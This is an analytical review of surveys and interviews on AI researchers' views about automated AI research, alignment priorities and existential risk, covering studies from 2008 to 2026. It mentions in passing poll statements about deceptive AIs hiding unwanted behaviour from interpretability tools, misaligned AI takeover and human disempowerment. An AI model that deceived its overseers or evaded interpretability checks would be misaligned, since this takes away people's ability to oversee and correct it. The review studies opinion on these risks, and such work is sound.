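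The best-developed reason for doubt is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, but its computing power would keep growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

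Most of the five interviewees thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. AI researchers could get more out of the same computers by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and testing ideas on small models first. But small tests can miss techniques that work only on large models. The interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks and probably represent people who expect fairly quick progress, which makes their emphasis on a bottleneck more striking.

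A shortage of good ideas could also slow takeoff. The research institute Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers for a report published in 2024. They disagreed widely about how quickly AI would automate their work, but agreed that engineering tasks such as coding and debugging would drive automation in the near term. Those tasks took most of their time, while forming hypotheses and planning took little. If engineering takes 80% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project goes five times faster, but it can't go any faster until AI also speeds up the remaining 20%. The speed of takeoff may therefore depend on whether AI can judge which ideas are worth testing, which even experienced scientists do badly.

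*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses the argument that real-world testing causes delays, because products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their developers can fix them. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. This is a stronger argument against rapid change across the whole economy than against rapid progress in writing code, because a computer can check code in seconds.

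### Company and academic researchers in 2025

The most detailed recent interviews on these questions are from August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 (14%) agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Most were general AI researchers rather than safety specialists, so their answers don't show how the views of the group McLean interviewed have changed.

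Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17, people feared that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand or respond to it. Yet 16 people also expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have both had these doubts and named automated AI research as a top risk. A questionnaire that sorted researchers into believers and sceptics would not have shown this overlap.

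The figure of 20 in 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues found seven participants through publications on subjects like self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Researchers who thought the idea silly were less likely to be found in these ways, or to spend an hour discussing it. Krueger, who supervised the study, had also told McLean that he took a very fast takeoff seriously. The team did look for dissenters, and they make no claim about a consensus.

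Field later reported that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that point, while academics more often thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough, such as in creativity or in telling good ideas from bad. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The two groups had only seven and nine people, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

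Everyone at the companies said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and that such talk was welcome. One academic said that raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants offered three explanations for the split: people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, staff there have seen predictions of failure proved wrong, and the companies have a financial interest in exaggeration. If the second is right, company researchers have better evidence than academics, and outsiders should give their views more weight. The other two are reasons to give their views less weight. The interviews can't separate these explanations, because participants were describing their own side or guessing about the other.

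The abstract and Field's later article also state some of the study's findings more strongly than the body of the paper does. In the body, Field and colleagues report that half of the 20 people who addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and that only four expected a public release. The abstract gives 17 of 25 for a similar expectation, without explaining the difference. Five participants clearly preferred transparency rules to fixed limits on AI research, often without being asked. The abstract says "almost all" participants favour transparency, and Field's later article says they "universally agreed" that the government and the public need to see more. These statements may be true, but Field gives no count for either.

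The split was less visible in public by 2026. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies could be close to automating AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with prominent academics such as Andrew Barto, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. However, these signatories and co-authors chose to take part, and the sceptical academics in Field's study may not have changed their views at all.

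The non-profit evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence about speed, drawing on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

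A doubling is at the bottom of the range that Forethought's five interviewees gave in 2024, but they were imagining a company with no human researchers left, and Anthropic still has many. If the two measures are comparable, the lower guesses for full automation now look like underestimates. In November 2026, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A year earlier, 16 of Field's interviewees had questioned whether it would.

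## Open polls, and researchers' guesses about each other's views

The interviewers of 2024 and 2025 picked the people they talked to. In an open poll, the organisers post a link on a forum that people in the field read, and anyone who sees it can answer. This is cheap, and it reaches newcomers and independent researchers whom no organiser would have thought to invite. But the organisers can't calculate a response rate, and those who do answer may care unusually strongly about the subject. (The organisers of a 2026 summit, whose poll appears in *Survey of AI safety*, had the opposite problem, because they had invited everyone they asked.)

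### Who answered AE Studio's survey

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe an open survey of about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. Their employer, AE Studio, is a for-profit company that was then new to the field. It posted a form on the forum LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent who was an alignment researcher with current grant funding. The donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 respondents, so about a quarter of the people in the results either weren't eligible or didn't choose a recipient.

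The reward may have affected who took part. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation. One respondent recalled that someone had promoted the survey in the camp's chat channel when the camp's funding was in doubt. The respondent filled it in for the $40 and was unsure whether they counted as an "alignment researcher". AE Studio replied that the camp's public appeal for money could explain why it received so many donations, and that only 7 of 124 participants reported being involved with it.

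A critic on LessWrong expected the sample to be junior and loosely attached to the field, partly because busy researchers would ignore a survey from an unfamiliar company. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These are reasonable replies to the suggestion that the respondents were outsiders, but most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field. The employers that respondents agreed to have listed don't include Google DeepMind or MIRI, and MIRI staff had moved the averages a lot in Bensinger's survey.

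Unlike Clarke and colleagues, AE Studio published its anonymised data, so readers could test whether the make-up of the sample affected the results. The respondent who had come through the camp's channel found that about 55% of researchers with a published paper supported a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development, compared with about 75% of those without one. A later survey with mostly published researchers could therefore show support ten points or so lower than AE Studio's did.

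### What they thought in 2024

Most respondents doubted that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. They also doubted that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio, which itself works on neglected approaches, concluded that funders should support them. The doubts give that conclusion some support, although a researcher could equally think that the existing approaches are right and need more people or time.

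More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". When a reader pointed out that this combines two questions, AE Studio replied that it had wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable, and that the item couldn't separate supporters of a full pause from supporters of a slowdown. In McLean's interviews, which ended in February 2024, the balance of opinion on a pause was the opposite of that on a slowdown. The 60% figure therefore shows discontent with the pace of development, but citing it as support for a pause would be a mistake.

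Most respondents disagreed with the claim that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and with the claim that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive. AE Studio's explanation is that capabilities research was moving so fast that alignment researchers could hardly speed it up. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, and some respondents may have thought, like several of McLean's interviewees, that almost any useful safety research risks advancing capabilities. Two respondents found the questions unclear.

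In 2024, most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. They answered before the acceleration in AI research that METR and Cotra described in November 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what they would answer now. Repeating the question wouldn't clearly show whether their views had changed, because "the next five years" would cover a different period. Someone who has always expected AGI in 2030 should have disagreed in spring 2024 and should agree in 2026.

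### What they thought their colleagues thought

Respondents answered the questions about the field twice, which was the survey's most unusual feature. They first rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and later rated "I think the community believes X". This is close to what titotal later proposed for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

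| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most people expect it |
| Alignment research that might advance capabilities | Generally acceptable | Generally unacceptable |
| Making the field more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |
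| Most promising research directions | Testing models and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same order |

On timelines and capabilities work, the typical respondent to AE Studio's survey wrongly assumed that others disagreed with them, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. AE Studio had been looking for something like the opposite error, the false consensus effect, in which people assume that others share their opinions.

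The ranking of research directions may have been easier to guess because papers, job advertisements and grants show what people choose to work on. Beliefs about timelines are less visible, and a few prolific writers who expect AGI soon can make their view seem typical. This explanation is speculative, since respondents gave only ratings, not reasons.

Part of the gap may also come from how AE Studio measured it. Respondents had to describe the whole community's view with a single point on the scale. If 60% of researchers disagree with a statement and 40% agree, a perfectly informed respondent might answer "somewhat disagree" or choose the middle. Accurate guesses would then bunch together while the actual views were spread out. AE Studio suggested that a better tool would let people predict the full distribution. The single-point format can't explain the results on timelines and capabilities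 work, where the guesses leaned in the opposite direction from the answers.

A more serious difficulty is that respondents were guessing about the community, and AE Studio checked their guesses against the people who had filled in its form. If those people are unrepresentative, a correct guess will look like an error. Something like this may have happened in a parallel survey that the company ran of about 250 people active in effective altruism. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but expected the community to put AI risk and other existential risks at the top. A researcher on a larger survey of the same movement objected that, among the more than 500 respondents there who worked at effective altruist organisations, AI risk and biosecurity did come top. The guesses fitted the larger survey better than the respondents' own answers did. (The surveys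 asked different questions, one about how promising a cause is and the other about how far to prioritise it, so sampling may not be the whole explanation.)

There is no larger survey of alignment researchers from 2024 to settle the matter in the same way. The respondents may have been wrong about their colleagues' timelines, or they may have been right about the wider field if the researchers who expected AGI sooner didn't fill in the survey.

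Respondents in both surveys overestimated how much their community values high intelligence compared with traits such as work ethic or the ability to collaborate. Berg and colleagues give a factor of about 2.5 for alignment researchers, but AE Studio's joint account of the two surveys gives that figure for effective altruists and describes the effect as strongest among them.

### How a field can misread itself

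If the misjudgements are real, they could affect which research gets funded and what outsiders think the field believes. Suppose that 70 of 100 researchers think it is fine to do alignment research that might slightly speed up AI, but each of them believes that most colleagues object. They might leave such projects out of their grant applications, and reviewers who privately approve might reject the few they receive to avoid an argument. Only the 30 who do object would argue their view in public, so outsiders would think the field agreed on a view that most of its members reject.

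Misjudging colleagues' views can also make a field look more divided than it is. Most of AE Studio's respondents wanted alignment research to draw on more disciplines, but they expected little enthusiasm from others. Someone who wanted to hire a psychologist might have expected objections that few colleagues would have raised.

This makes it harder to track opinion through what people say in public. If the 70 researchers in the example learned the true figures, many might start saying what they had thought all along, and a reader of their blog posts would mistake this for a sudden change of mind. Similarly, when McLean's interviewees listed the community's mistakes, they were partly reporting their impressions of other people, and AE Studio's results suggest that such impressions can be wrong.

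### The 2026 polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, held two rounds of open polls in 2026. The first round opened in June with seven statements. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) hoped these would show where the main disagreements lay (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*). The second round opened on 30 July, and CaML reported its results in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking*.

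For the second round, 14 invited researchers, including Scott Alexander, rated 14 statements in private. CaML then posted those statements and one more on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they received 1,444 votes. That averages 96 votes per statement, so as few as about a hundred people may have voted. CaML also advertised the polls on LessWrong and in an open thread on Alexander's blog, so some of the "community" may have been interested readers who had never worked on alignment.

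Votes ranged from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML reported the average vote, which it calls the "lean", and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Several statements concerned "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which CaML contrasted with existential risks, or "x-risks".

| Statement | Community | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers should promote compassion alongside traits such as honesty | 89% agreed; lean +2.4, standard deviation 1.9 | Not asked |
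| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | 84% agreed | Lean +0.4, standard deviation 2.6 |
| At the margin, s-risk work is more important than x-risk work | Lean −1.2 | Lean +1.2, standard deviation 3.2 |
| Research on s-risks is making good progress and is on track | 3 of 73 agreed; lean −2.0 | Leaned towards disagreement |
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | Standard deviation 3.1 | Answers on both sides |

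The last statement divided the community most, and the comparison of s-risks with x-risks divided the panel most. The standard deviation would be about 3.2 if votes were spread evenly across the scale's eleven whole-number points, and almost the same, 3.0, if half the voters chose −3 and half chose +3. The votes on non-human suffering looked more like a split between two opposing camps than an even spread.

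The comparison of s-risks with x-risks also produced the widest gap between the panel, which averaged +1.2, and the community, which averaged −1.2. The choice of panelists probably explains this gap more than expertise does. Howie Lempel, a reader, counted about five of the 14 panelists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more with similar interests. He doubted that anyone would describe close to half of core alignment researchers that way. If those seven panelists averaged +3.5, the other seven would have averaged −1.1, almost the same as the community. An organiser accepted the criticism. CaML's write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks, but the LessWrong version mentions the problem only among the caveats near the end.

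### When vague statements look like disagreement

Many voters complained that they didn't know what they were voting on. Vasco Grilo wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. "Post-AGI", for example, could describe a world that already exists or one that never will. He wanted statements precise enough for a forecasting website, and said he would otherwise give the results very little weight.

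An ambiguous statement can make a field look sharply divided even when its members agree about everything except what the statement means. Suppose they would all vote +3 on one natural reading and −3 on another. If half the voters adopt each reading, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, which is as large as almost any in CaML's results.

The statement about non-human suffering could well be an example. CaML suspected that people who agreed were comparing the attention such suffering gets with how much is at stake, while those who disagreed were comparing it with the attention it gets from society at large. A person could consistently believe that AI safety researchers pay it more attention than most people do, but still far less than it deserves. Some of the disagreement was real, though, as one voter questioned whether training AI systems to care about animals was desirable,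 since it might lead to bad outcomes for humans.

Another statement was that if animals still exist in a post-AGI world, "animal suffering will not persist". Some voters took this to mean that no animal would ever suffer again, and disagreed because suffering is part of nature. One assumed it covered only suffering caused by humans, such as in factory farming. Miles Tidmarsh, an organiser, explained that it included wild animals and that a reduction of 99.9% would count as close to solved. He compared it to hunger in France, which people can call solved even though some people there still go hungry.

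The 84% agreement about deceptive AIs is also hard to interpret. The commenter rpd thought it overwhelmingly likely that an AI would hide something from the tools at least once, which would make the statement literally true. Tidmarsh replied that the organisers had been thinking of the balance in strategically vital situations, and that fully disagreeing meant being confident that the tools would basically solve deception detection. Voters who read the statement literally would have agreed even if they trusted the tools in most cases. The vague wording may have produced an apparent consensus, as vagueness probably did in the 2023 survey of safety practices.

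The organisers also added clarifications after the panel had voted, and at least one more while the public poll was open. One voter changed an answer considerably after learning the intended meaning of "values alignment" from the comments. So the panel, the early voters and the late voters answered slightly different questions.

The voting scale had a similar problem. CaML told people that "% agree is your % credence", meaning the probability they gave the statement. Someone who gave a statement a 30% chance might then have chosen "30% agree", which counts as agreement. But in the first round, Tidmarsh had explained that "30% disagree" would mean "probably not". CaML also couldn't distinguish a voter who chose the middle after careful thought from one who had no idea.

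The organisers deliberately left some terms vague. In Brazilek and colleagues' discussion of the first round, Tidmarsh said that "robust alignment" was meant to include each voter's own view of how hard alignment is. In the second round, he defended the loose use of "AI consciousness", saying that a stricter definition would have forced people to judge priorities within that area as well. In the discussion of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), Jonah Woodward, who expected to take a larger part in future surveys, told Grilo that he would think about how specific the statements should be, but that more clarification could make the polls less accessible. CaML had asked people to spend less than five minutes on them.

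That is a fair defence of polls meant to start a discussion, and the comments did reveal several misunderstandings that the averages would have hidden. But it doesn't make the averages a good measure of disagreement. CaML conceded in its write-up that it needed tighter wording, and suggested that confusion over terms was making consensus harder to reach.

Grilo thought the results might still be informative if CaML repeated the questions over time. However, none of the 15 statements in the second round repeated any of the seven in the first. In June, voters judged whether alignment to specific values was underrated relative to control. In July and August, they judged whether the risks of such alignment backfiring outweighed its benefits. Someone could agree with both statements. Tidmarsh's forum posts through November 2026 include no separate report on the first round and no third round.

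## Polls of people attending expert meetings

The organisers of an expert meeting know exactly whom they are polling, unlike CaML and AE Studio. But they usually choose guests based on considerations such as who would benefit from talking to whom, so the guest list may not represent the field. The guests also have the same meeting agenda and sometimes the same reading list, and may answer the poll after hearing each other's arguments.

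### The Oxford conference of 2008

The earliest such poll took place in July 2008 at a four-day conference on global catastrophes held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
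|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. It was also the only cause with the same median probability for a billion deaths as for extinction. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction was a hundred times lower than for a billion deaths. Respondents apparently thought that if a superintelligent AI could kill a billion people, it would probably kill everyone.

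Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people answered. Bostrom later described them as mainly academic experts on various catastrophic risks, and warned that they might not represent experts more widely. Some contributors to a new book on such risks attended the conference, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The speakers included Yudkowsky, but also the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano. The 5% for AI therefore probably came mostly from people who specialised in something else.

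Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They expected several biases, including the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. Three days of lectures on the end of civilisation would have given respondents many such examples. They also mentioned unpacking bias, where people give a higher total probability when a question lists the possible causes separately.

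The medians exclude blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. If so, the medians could be much too high. For example, if 60 people returned the form and 20 of them left the AI question blank because they thought the risk was nil, counting those blanks as zeros would lower the median to the lower quartile of the other 40 answers.

The poll also had open questions. Several people added a totalitarian world government to the list of dangers, which the guests at a 2026 summit later treated as a priority. Respondents already disagreed over whether to hold AI back or to develop it first. When asked what they would recommend to policymakers, some wanted governments not to fund technologies such as AI at all, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first.

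### Fifty-nine guests at the 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences for the effective altruism movement, also holds a small invitation-only meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people about to attend, and later published the answers of the 59 who consented to publication. The organisers described these respondents as "leaders and key thinkers" in the communities working on existential risk and AI safety. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted most of the write-up, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

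The description is hard to reconcile with CEA's account of the event three years earlier. In *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, CEA said it expected about 160 people and wanted a mix who would make useful connections, rather than a collection of those doing the most valuable work. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended less well-known contacts. If CEA used similar methods in 2026, some of the respondents were invited because they were less well known.

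The organisers acknowledged that publishing only the answers of those who consented added another source of bias. They didn't say how many guests there were. If there were 160 again, the published answers cover 37% of them. The team behind another invitation-only meeting, the Meta Coordination Forum of 2023, reported that 41 of 45 invitees had answered, named most of them, and warned that the results were only the average view of people who had accepted an invitation.

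### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

The first question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The interquartile range ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%.

Nine of the 59 respondents (15%) answered 70% or more, and they account for much of the gap between the mean and the median. They contribute at least 9 × 70/59 ≈ 11 points to the mean. Without them, the mean would be at most 28%.

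The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Citing the 25% as the chance of an AI catastrophe therefore attributes to AI some risk that respondents attributed to other things. The figure also isn't comparable to the 5% from 2008 because, as a commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* pointed out, that poll covered only extinction by superintelligent AI.

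Respondents had more trouble with the term "disempowerment" than with "extinction". One didn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another wouldn't count a world where people had deliberately handed power to a successor species that shared many of their values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. A fourth thought that giving up control would probably end badly whatever methods people used to align the AI, so disempowerment made extinction quite likely too.

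Guests with the same beliefs can give very different answers depending on which of these readings they use. For example, a guest might expect an 8% chance of extinction, a 7% chance that AI systems take over and discard human values, and a 30% chance that people willingly hand over control to AI systems that share their values. That guest would answer 15% if they don't count a willing handover and 45% if they do. Those two answers are close to the quartiles of the whole survey, so some of the measured disagreement about risk may come from different interpretations of a word.

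### When AGI would arrive

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than a human worker. They told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of all respondents, 22% gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% gave at least that chance by 2035.

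In an optional question, 48 people also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance. The median was 2030, three years before the median for a 50% chance.

The definition includes physical work, and several respondents said that this made their dates later. One thought that more than 10% of roles, such as builder, barber and restaurant server, are manual or otherwise need a human-like body. Another expected robots to be the limiting factor and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs. The instruction to ignore adoption had the opposite effect. One respondent noted that many arguments for slow progress are about how long businesses take to use new abilities, which the question excluded.

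Half of the answers fell within a five-year span, but each attendee may still have been very unsure. Commenters on the results discussed Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example. In January 2026, his 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 people, the margin of error runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no link. The 2100 deadline can't explain a link, since the latest date anyone gave for even odds of AGI was 2045. A more natural explanation is that an early AGI leaves less time to prepare, but many of the guests must have had other reasons for being optimistic or pessimistic.

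### Where the guests wanted more resources

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several dangers and fields. The response scale ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2).

AI-enabled human takeover, with a permanent authoritarian state as the example, had the highest mean, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more" for it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well and not just to avoid disaster, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, which had dominated the field's discussions for most of its history, averaged −0.14.

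One respondent explained the preference for work on human takeover by comparing it with AI-enabled bioterrorism. National security agencies will probably deal with bioterrorism, the respondent argued, so outsiders can leave more of that work to them. But those agencies might cause an authoritarian takeover, so somebody else has to work on that risk. Another respondent thought politicians and the public would find human takeover easier to understand.

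The lean against misaligned takeover is tiny. A mean of −0.14 corresponds to a total of −8 across 59 people, so the mean would have been zero if eight of those who answered "less" had chosen the middle option. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error would be 0.13, putting the mean about one standard error from zero.

The overall result also combines opposing views. People who gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. Since the median date was 2033, at least 30 of the 59 were in the later group. If, for example, 29 people in the earlier group averaged +0.2, the 30 in the later group must have averaged about −0.46. The write-up attributes the overall result almost entirely to the later group.

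The published results don't include the guests' reasons for this split. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may think there is no time to reform institutions and that everything depends on whether the first AGI systems do what people want. Someone who expects it in 2040 may trust the growing alignment field to make progress by then, and worry more about who will control the technology. Guests also disagreed about alignment in the memos they wrote for the summit. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful actions). Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, and that the same faults would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones.

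In response to another question, 58 people each chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

That ranking sounds worse for technical research than it is. If everyone had used all three choices, the average sub-field would have received 3/14 of the possible votes, or support from 21% of respondents. Technical safety was three or four people short of that. Respondents were also choosing where to add resources, and a guest who considered technical research the most important field of all could leave it out because it already had the most money and staff. (O'Brien and colleagues had asked their specialists to rate technical areas only, so their results can't show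 whether technical work should come before politics.)

The meaning of "resource" is also unclear. The organisers report broad agreement in the memos that a lack of talent, rather than funding, was holding AI safety back. A respondent who thought a field had plenty of money but too few experienced leaders could answer "more" or "less", depending on whether they had people or money in mind. One respondent wrote that the whole question depended on who was giving the money and how. Another wanted a pause or slowdown in AI development added as a separate category, and would have given it "much more".

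### More of a bigger total, or a bigger share

Jan, a commenter on the published results, thought the question was confusing and so was not surprised by the lean against misaligned takeover. Jan guessed that some guests had voted for more of everything, as if the total could grow, while others had probably assumed a fixed total, so that more for one area would mean less for another.

For example, suppose the community spends 100 units today and a guest would like it to spend 150, divided as in the table.

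| | Spending now | Guest's ideal | Answer if the total can grow | Answer if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 60 | 75 | More (+1) | Less (−1), as its share falls from 60% to 50% |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 5 | 20 | Much more (+2) | Much more (+2), as its share rises from 5% to 13% |
| Everything else | 35 | 55 | More (+1) | About the same (0), as its share rises from 35% to 37% |

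The guest's opinion of misaligned takeover is scored +1 or −1 depending only on how they read the question. If all 59 guests had held this same opinion, with 25 assuming a growing total and 34 a fixed one, the mean would have been −0.15, which is almost the published result.

The published averages also mean different things under each reading. If the total can grow, a vote for "less" on misaligned takeover is a harsh judgement, because the voter wants to shrink the work even when new money is available. If the total is fixed, the same vote may come from someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger but would move a little money to a neglected one. A vote for "more" on human takeover is a stronger judgement when the total is fixed, because the voter then has to give up something else.

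At least one respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support, and so answered according to which seemed most neglected. Such answers show the order in which someone would add money, but not whether they would cut anything.

Jan argued that people who assume a fixed total have to give some area a negative score to be consistent. This is true of anyone who wants an increase in another area, but their scores don't have to add up to zero. In the last column of the table, cutting a large area by one sixth frees enough to more than double a small one, and the scores add up to +1. So the positive averages for human takeover and better futures don't prove that most guests assumed a growing total.

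The preference for more work on human takeover holds under both readings, but the slight lean against work on misaligned takeover holds under only one. The split by timelines is harder to explain by differences in reading, because people with later timelines would need to have been much more likely to assume a fixed total, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

The Meta Coordination Forum survey asked what percentage of the effective altruism community's resources should go to each cause. On average, respondents gave 47% to existential risk from AI. Asking for percentages forces people to make trade-offs, and readers can compare the answers with actual spending if that is known.

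### Did the memos produce the agreement?

Jan mainly objected to how the agreement on human takeover came about. In Jan's account, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and gave them memos in which some of that circle's most prominent members argued for more work on human takeover. The organisers then polled the guests and announced that leaders of the field agreed. Jan thought the circle represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and that the poll mostly amplified views that were already prominent.

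The organiser who replied agreed that some talks on the agenda and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some guests took the survey after reading those memos. But the organisers had picked out memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by guests' votes instead. Guests voted heavily for memos on the dangers of AI that obeys its owners, while some of the organisers' picks got fewer votes. The organiser added that many guests would have thought about these questions beforehand, since disagreement about how the field spent its resources was part of the reason for the survey. Many had also probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, although the organiser didn't have complete data.

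The votes show that guests liked the memos on human takeover, but this is weak evidence on either side, because one would expect it whether the guests already agreed with the memos or were persuaded by them. It would be more useful to compare the answers of people who responded before the memos went up with those of people who responded later. Similar support in both groups would answer much of Jan's objection.

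Even without that comparison, the memos would need to have had a large effect to overturn the result. Support for more work on human takeover would fall below half only if at least 14 of the 43 supporters gave that answer because of the memos. About a third of supporters would then have changed their answer within weeks, on a subject many had worked on for years. That is possible, but it seems more likely that a majority already supported more work and the memos enlarged it.

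Persuasion reduces how much each extra answer is worth, even though a guest who changes their mind after reading a good argument may now be closer to the truth. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers estimate existential risks, explains that averaging many opinions improves accuracy when people judge independently, because their errors tend to cancel out. When people share a bias, or worry about what biased peers will think, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one.

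The guests probably weren't fully independent even before they read any memos. Attendees at the Meta Coordination Forum rated how far their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to the funder Open Philanthropy, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). They were a different group, who run the effective altruism movement's own institutions, but they moved in much the same circles.

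### Which schools of thought were in the room

Jan had described the guests as selected for the outlook of effective altruism and of two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organiser thought this was fair for an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter objected that the reply missed the point, because plenty of people care about existential risk without sharing that outlook. The commenter listed five such groups:

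- people around MIRI
- people around Pause AI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

A guest replied that about two and a half of the five had been "decently" represented.

The commenter had expected roughly that, and was more concerned about whether the invitations had gone to the strongest critics of the consensus within each group. The commenter named Yudkowsky for MIRI, Holly Elmore for Pause AI and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, for academic machine learning. Without knowing the guest list, the commenter guessed the summit would do moderately well on this test. The commenter also thought any gathering this large included too many people who were not intellectual leaders for the average to represent "AI safety leaders".

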